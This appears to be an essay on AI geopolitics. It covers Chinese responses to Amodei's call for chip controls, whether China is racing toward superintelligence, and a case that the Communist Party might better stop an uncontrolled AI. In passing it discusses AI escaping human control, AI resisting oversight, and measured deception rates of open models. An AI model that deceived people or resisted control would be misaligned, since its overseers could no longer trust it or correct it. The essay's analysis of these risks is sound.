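In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked American companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips from China. The Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook" in a commentary published the next day. The Chinese text, which survives in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), uses the words 冷战剧本, literally "Cold War script". The newsletter writer Alberto Romero wrongly attributes the phrase to Xi, who was at the BRICS summit in New Delhi when the commentary appeared. An Associated Press report, Business Standard's *Beijing hits back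 at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), credits the phrase to the newspaper.

A commerce ministry remark was also misreported. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) writes that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony. But Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* shows that the ministry said this days before the essay appeared. The ministry was answering an American accusation that Chinese companies copy American models by *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs.

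The Foreign Ministry did respond to the essay, in milder language. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). For "fear-mongering", the Chinese wording in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026) is closer to "spreading threat narratives". The next day Guo said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that Chinese authorities had just released a third version of their AI safety framework.

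These differences matter for judging whether Beijing would negotiate. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, so its commentary probably doesn't stray far from what officials will tolerate. But a tabloid's insult doesn't commit Xi to anything, and Guo's answers left more room for talks.

The commentary concedes that losing control of AI is a danger to all humanity, and argues that shutting China out would increase the danger because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI. This argument is impartial and partly good, since safety rules that bind only American companies will not stop a Chinese model from causing an accident. However, it is possible to deny China chips and still include it in safety talks, as Amodei proposes. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that this was contradictory. It would be fairer to call the proposal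 hard to sell, because Amodei wants help from a country whose progress he is trying to slow.

Several Chinese critics focus on motives. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had made a similar charge about the company's May paper. The charge may be true, but it doesn't refute the essay.

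In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China. Both camps do say they want to stay ahead. But if slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as proof of containment, neither is much evidence for it. The experts could say which American proposal would change their minds, perhaps a slowdown with no new limits on chips.

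Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, offered a better principle when he told Global Times that humans should keep ultimate control of AI "regardless of who develops it". That principle applies to China without any change of names.

### Is China racing?

The American argument from self-defence usually assumes that China is trying to win the race to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge University, disputed this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the race is mainly a story told in the West. One of his co-authors on a later paper writes in Transformer that the story may rest on basic misunderstandings of Chinese priorities and has distorted debate in both countries.

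Some of China's actions support these arguments. Beijing kept out H200 chips that its AI companies badly wanted, and Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI than about reaching AGI. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner, and adds that Beijing doesn't intend to slow down just because Americans are afraid of their own models.

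There is also good evidence that China is competing. The State Council set its 2030 target in 2017, and Transformer itself dates American fears of losing to that year, so American companies had some basis for the story. In 2018, Xi spoke of winning the initiative. Some Chinese executives have also adopted the American goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba called superintelligence the ultimate aim.

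Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, writes about competition more bluntly than officials do. His *China's AI Strategy* recommends using "all available tools", including subsidies and diplomatic pressure, to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. He compares the plan to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. His speech *China's AI Moment* calls the contest for industrial leadership "a zero-sum game" and says the market for large models is really a contest for "dominance over global political ideology".

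Di argues mostly from national partiality. He wants other countries to depend on Chinese AI because that would be good for China. A Kenyan might still benefit from Chinese AI's low prices, but she should read his essay alongside the official promises of a shared future. Di is a professor, not a government spokesman, so his views don't prove that the promises are insincere, but they do show that an influential version of the AI race story comes from China.

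*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who worries about a race between companies, and his rivals may be Chinese as well as American. Liu writes low-level code that makes AI run efficiently, and he expects AI to do this as well as he does within about a year. He says that other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped working, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply, and particularly doesn't want Anthropic to control it. This reverses Amodei's fear of China, but Liu's answer is cheap AI for everyone rather than a Chinese monopoly.

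Whether China is racing depends on which race a speaker means. China is plainly competing to build AI into its industries and to sell it abroad. There is much less evidence that its government is rushing to build superintelligence first, and an American who claims that it is should have to cite more than the 2017 plan. Chinese officials who say that China wants only cooperation should have to explain that plan and Xi's words about winning.

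### A party that won't give up control

In 2026 a Western writer who had always assumed that American companies must win made an impartial case for a Chinese lead. The idea came from a podcast interview with Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. The Communist Party is determined to keep power, which an AI that escaped human control would threaten, so the Party might stop such an AI sooner than an American government that prefers to leave companies alone. On this argument, people who think worse of the Party's obsession with control have more reason to trust the Party to prevent this disaster.

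The writer found some evidence that China is willing to put other goals before speed. It turned away American chips while it was behind, and its government publicised court rulings that protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. The Party also seems to be planning to place officials in agencies and companies to watch for AI that resists control.

The case has to pass the same five tests as the senator's. The first is which country has better institutions, here only for stopping a dangerous AI. Secrecy might settle that, although China's low democracy scores don't. The writer thought of Chernobyl, where Soviet officials hid bad news. Similarly, in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer in China who was frightened by an AI would have to tell the right superior and hope that he listened, while an American engineer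 could also go to the newspapers.

The Party must then be able to control the AI, not just want to. Its wish for control might even increase the danger, because if it used AI to check the loyalty of its own officials, the AI would gain power over the people meant to supervise it. The writer also looked for evidence for the common worry that training models to censor themselves teaches them to deceive, and found none. In one comparison of open models, a Chinese model deceived least, in 14.5 percent of cases, while two American models deceived in about 47 and 59 percent.

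The treatment of foreigners is usually the hardest test, but it is easier here because an AI beyond anyone's control would endanger Kenyans as much as Chinese people. The Party would protect Kenyans by protecting itself. But this reasoning covers only that danger, because the Party's wish to keep power gives it no reason to treat Kenyans well if the AI stays obedient.

The earlier invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a US lead has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, and that nobody gains anything in that case. The world's expected total is then 0.9 × 32.02, or about 28.8. A Chinese lead, which totals 31.65 if all goes well, is better as long as its own risk of loss of control is below about 9 percent, so the Party needs to be only slightly more careful. But if people in third countries gain 1 each from a Chinese lead instead of 3, its total is 18.75, which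 is worse than the US lead's even if the Chinese lead carries no risk.

There are other options besides these two leads. With the original figures, shared development would be better than even a perfectly safe Chinese lead, unless shared development had more than about a 26 percent chance of disaster. Stricter American safety laws might also bring much of the benefit the writer hopes to get from the Party.

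The hardest test is the last one, whether pursuing the lead would destroy its advantage. The evidence of Chinese caution comes from a country that is behind and, in some respects, isn't moving as fast as it could. To overtake the United States, China might have to take the chips, let companies replace workers faster, and ignore warnings from nervous officials. If it won this way, it might no longer be the cautious country the writer described. The writer also admits that China may have been cautious only because its leaders don't expect superintelligence soon.

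Changing the country is useful here too. Any ruler determined to stay in power has the same reason as the Party to fear an AI that nobody controls. That includes a Saudi king or an American president who had abolished elections. Someone who would trust the Party with the lead, but not these other rulers, must be relying on some further belief about China.

The writer admitted that the question needed more expertise than they claimed to have, that a sufficiently capable AI might be impossible for anyone to stop, and that American companies did seem to take more care over safety. As a citizen of a US ally, the writer would probably still prefer the United States to win if AI remained obedient. The writer concluded only that a Chinese victory, which they thought unlikely, might not be much worse than an American one.

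This conclusion deserves a little extra attention because it goes against the loyalty expected of a Westerner. But the writer mentions no case in which the Party stopped work on a powerful model because it might escape control. One well-documented case would strengthen the argument considerably.
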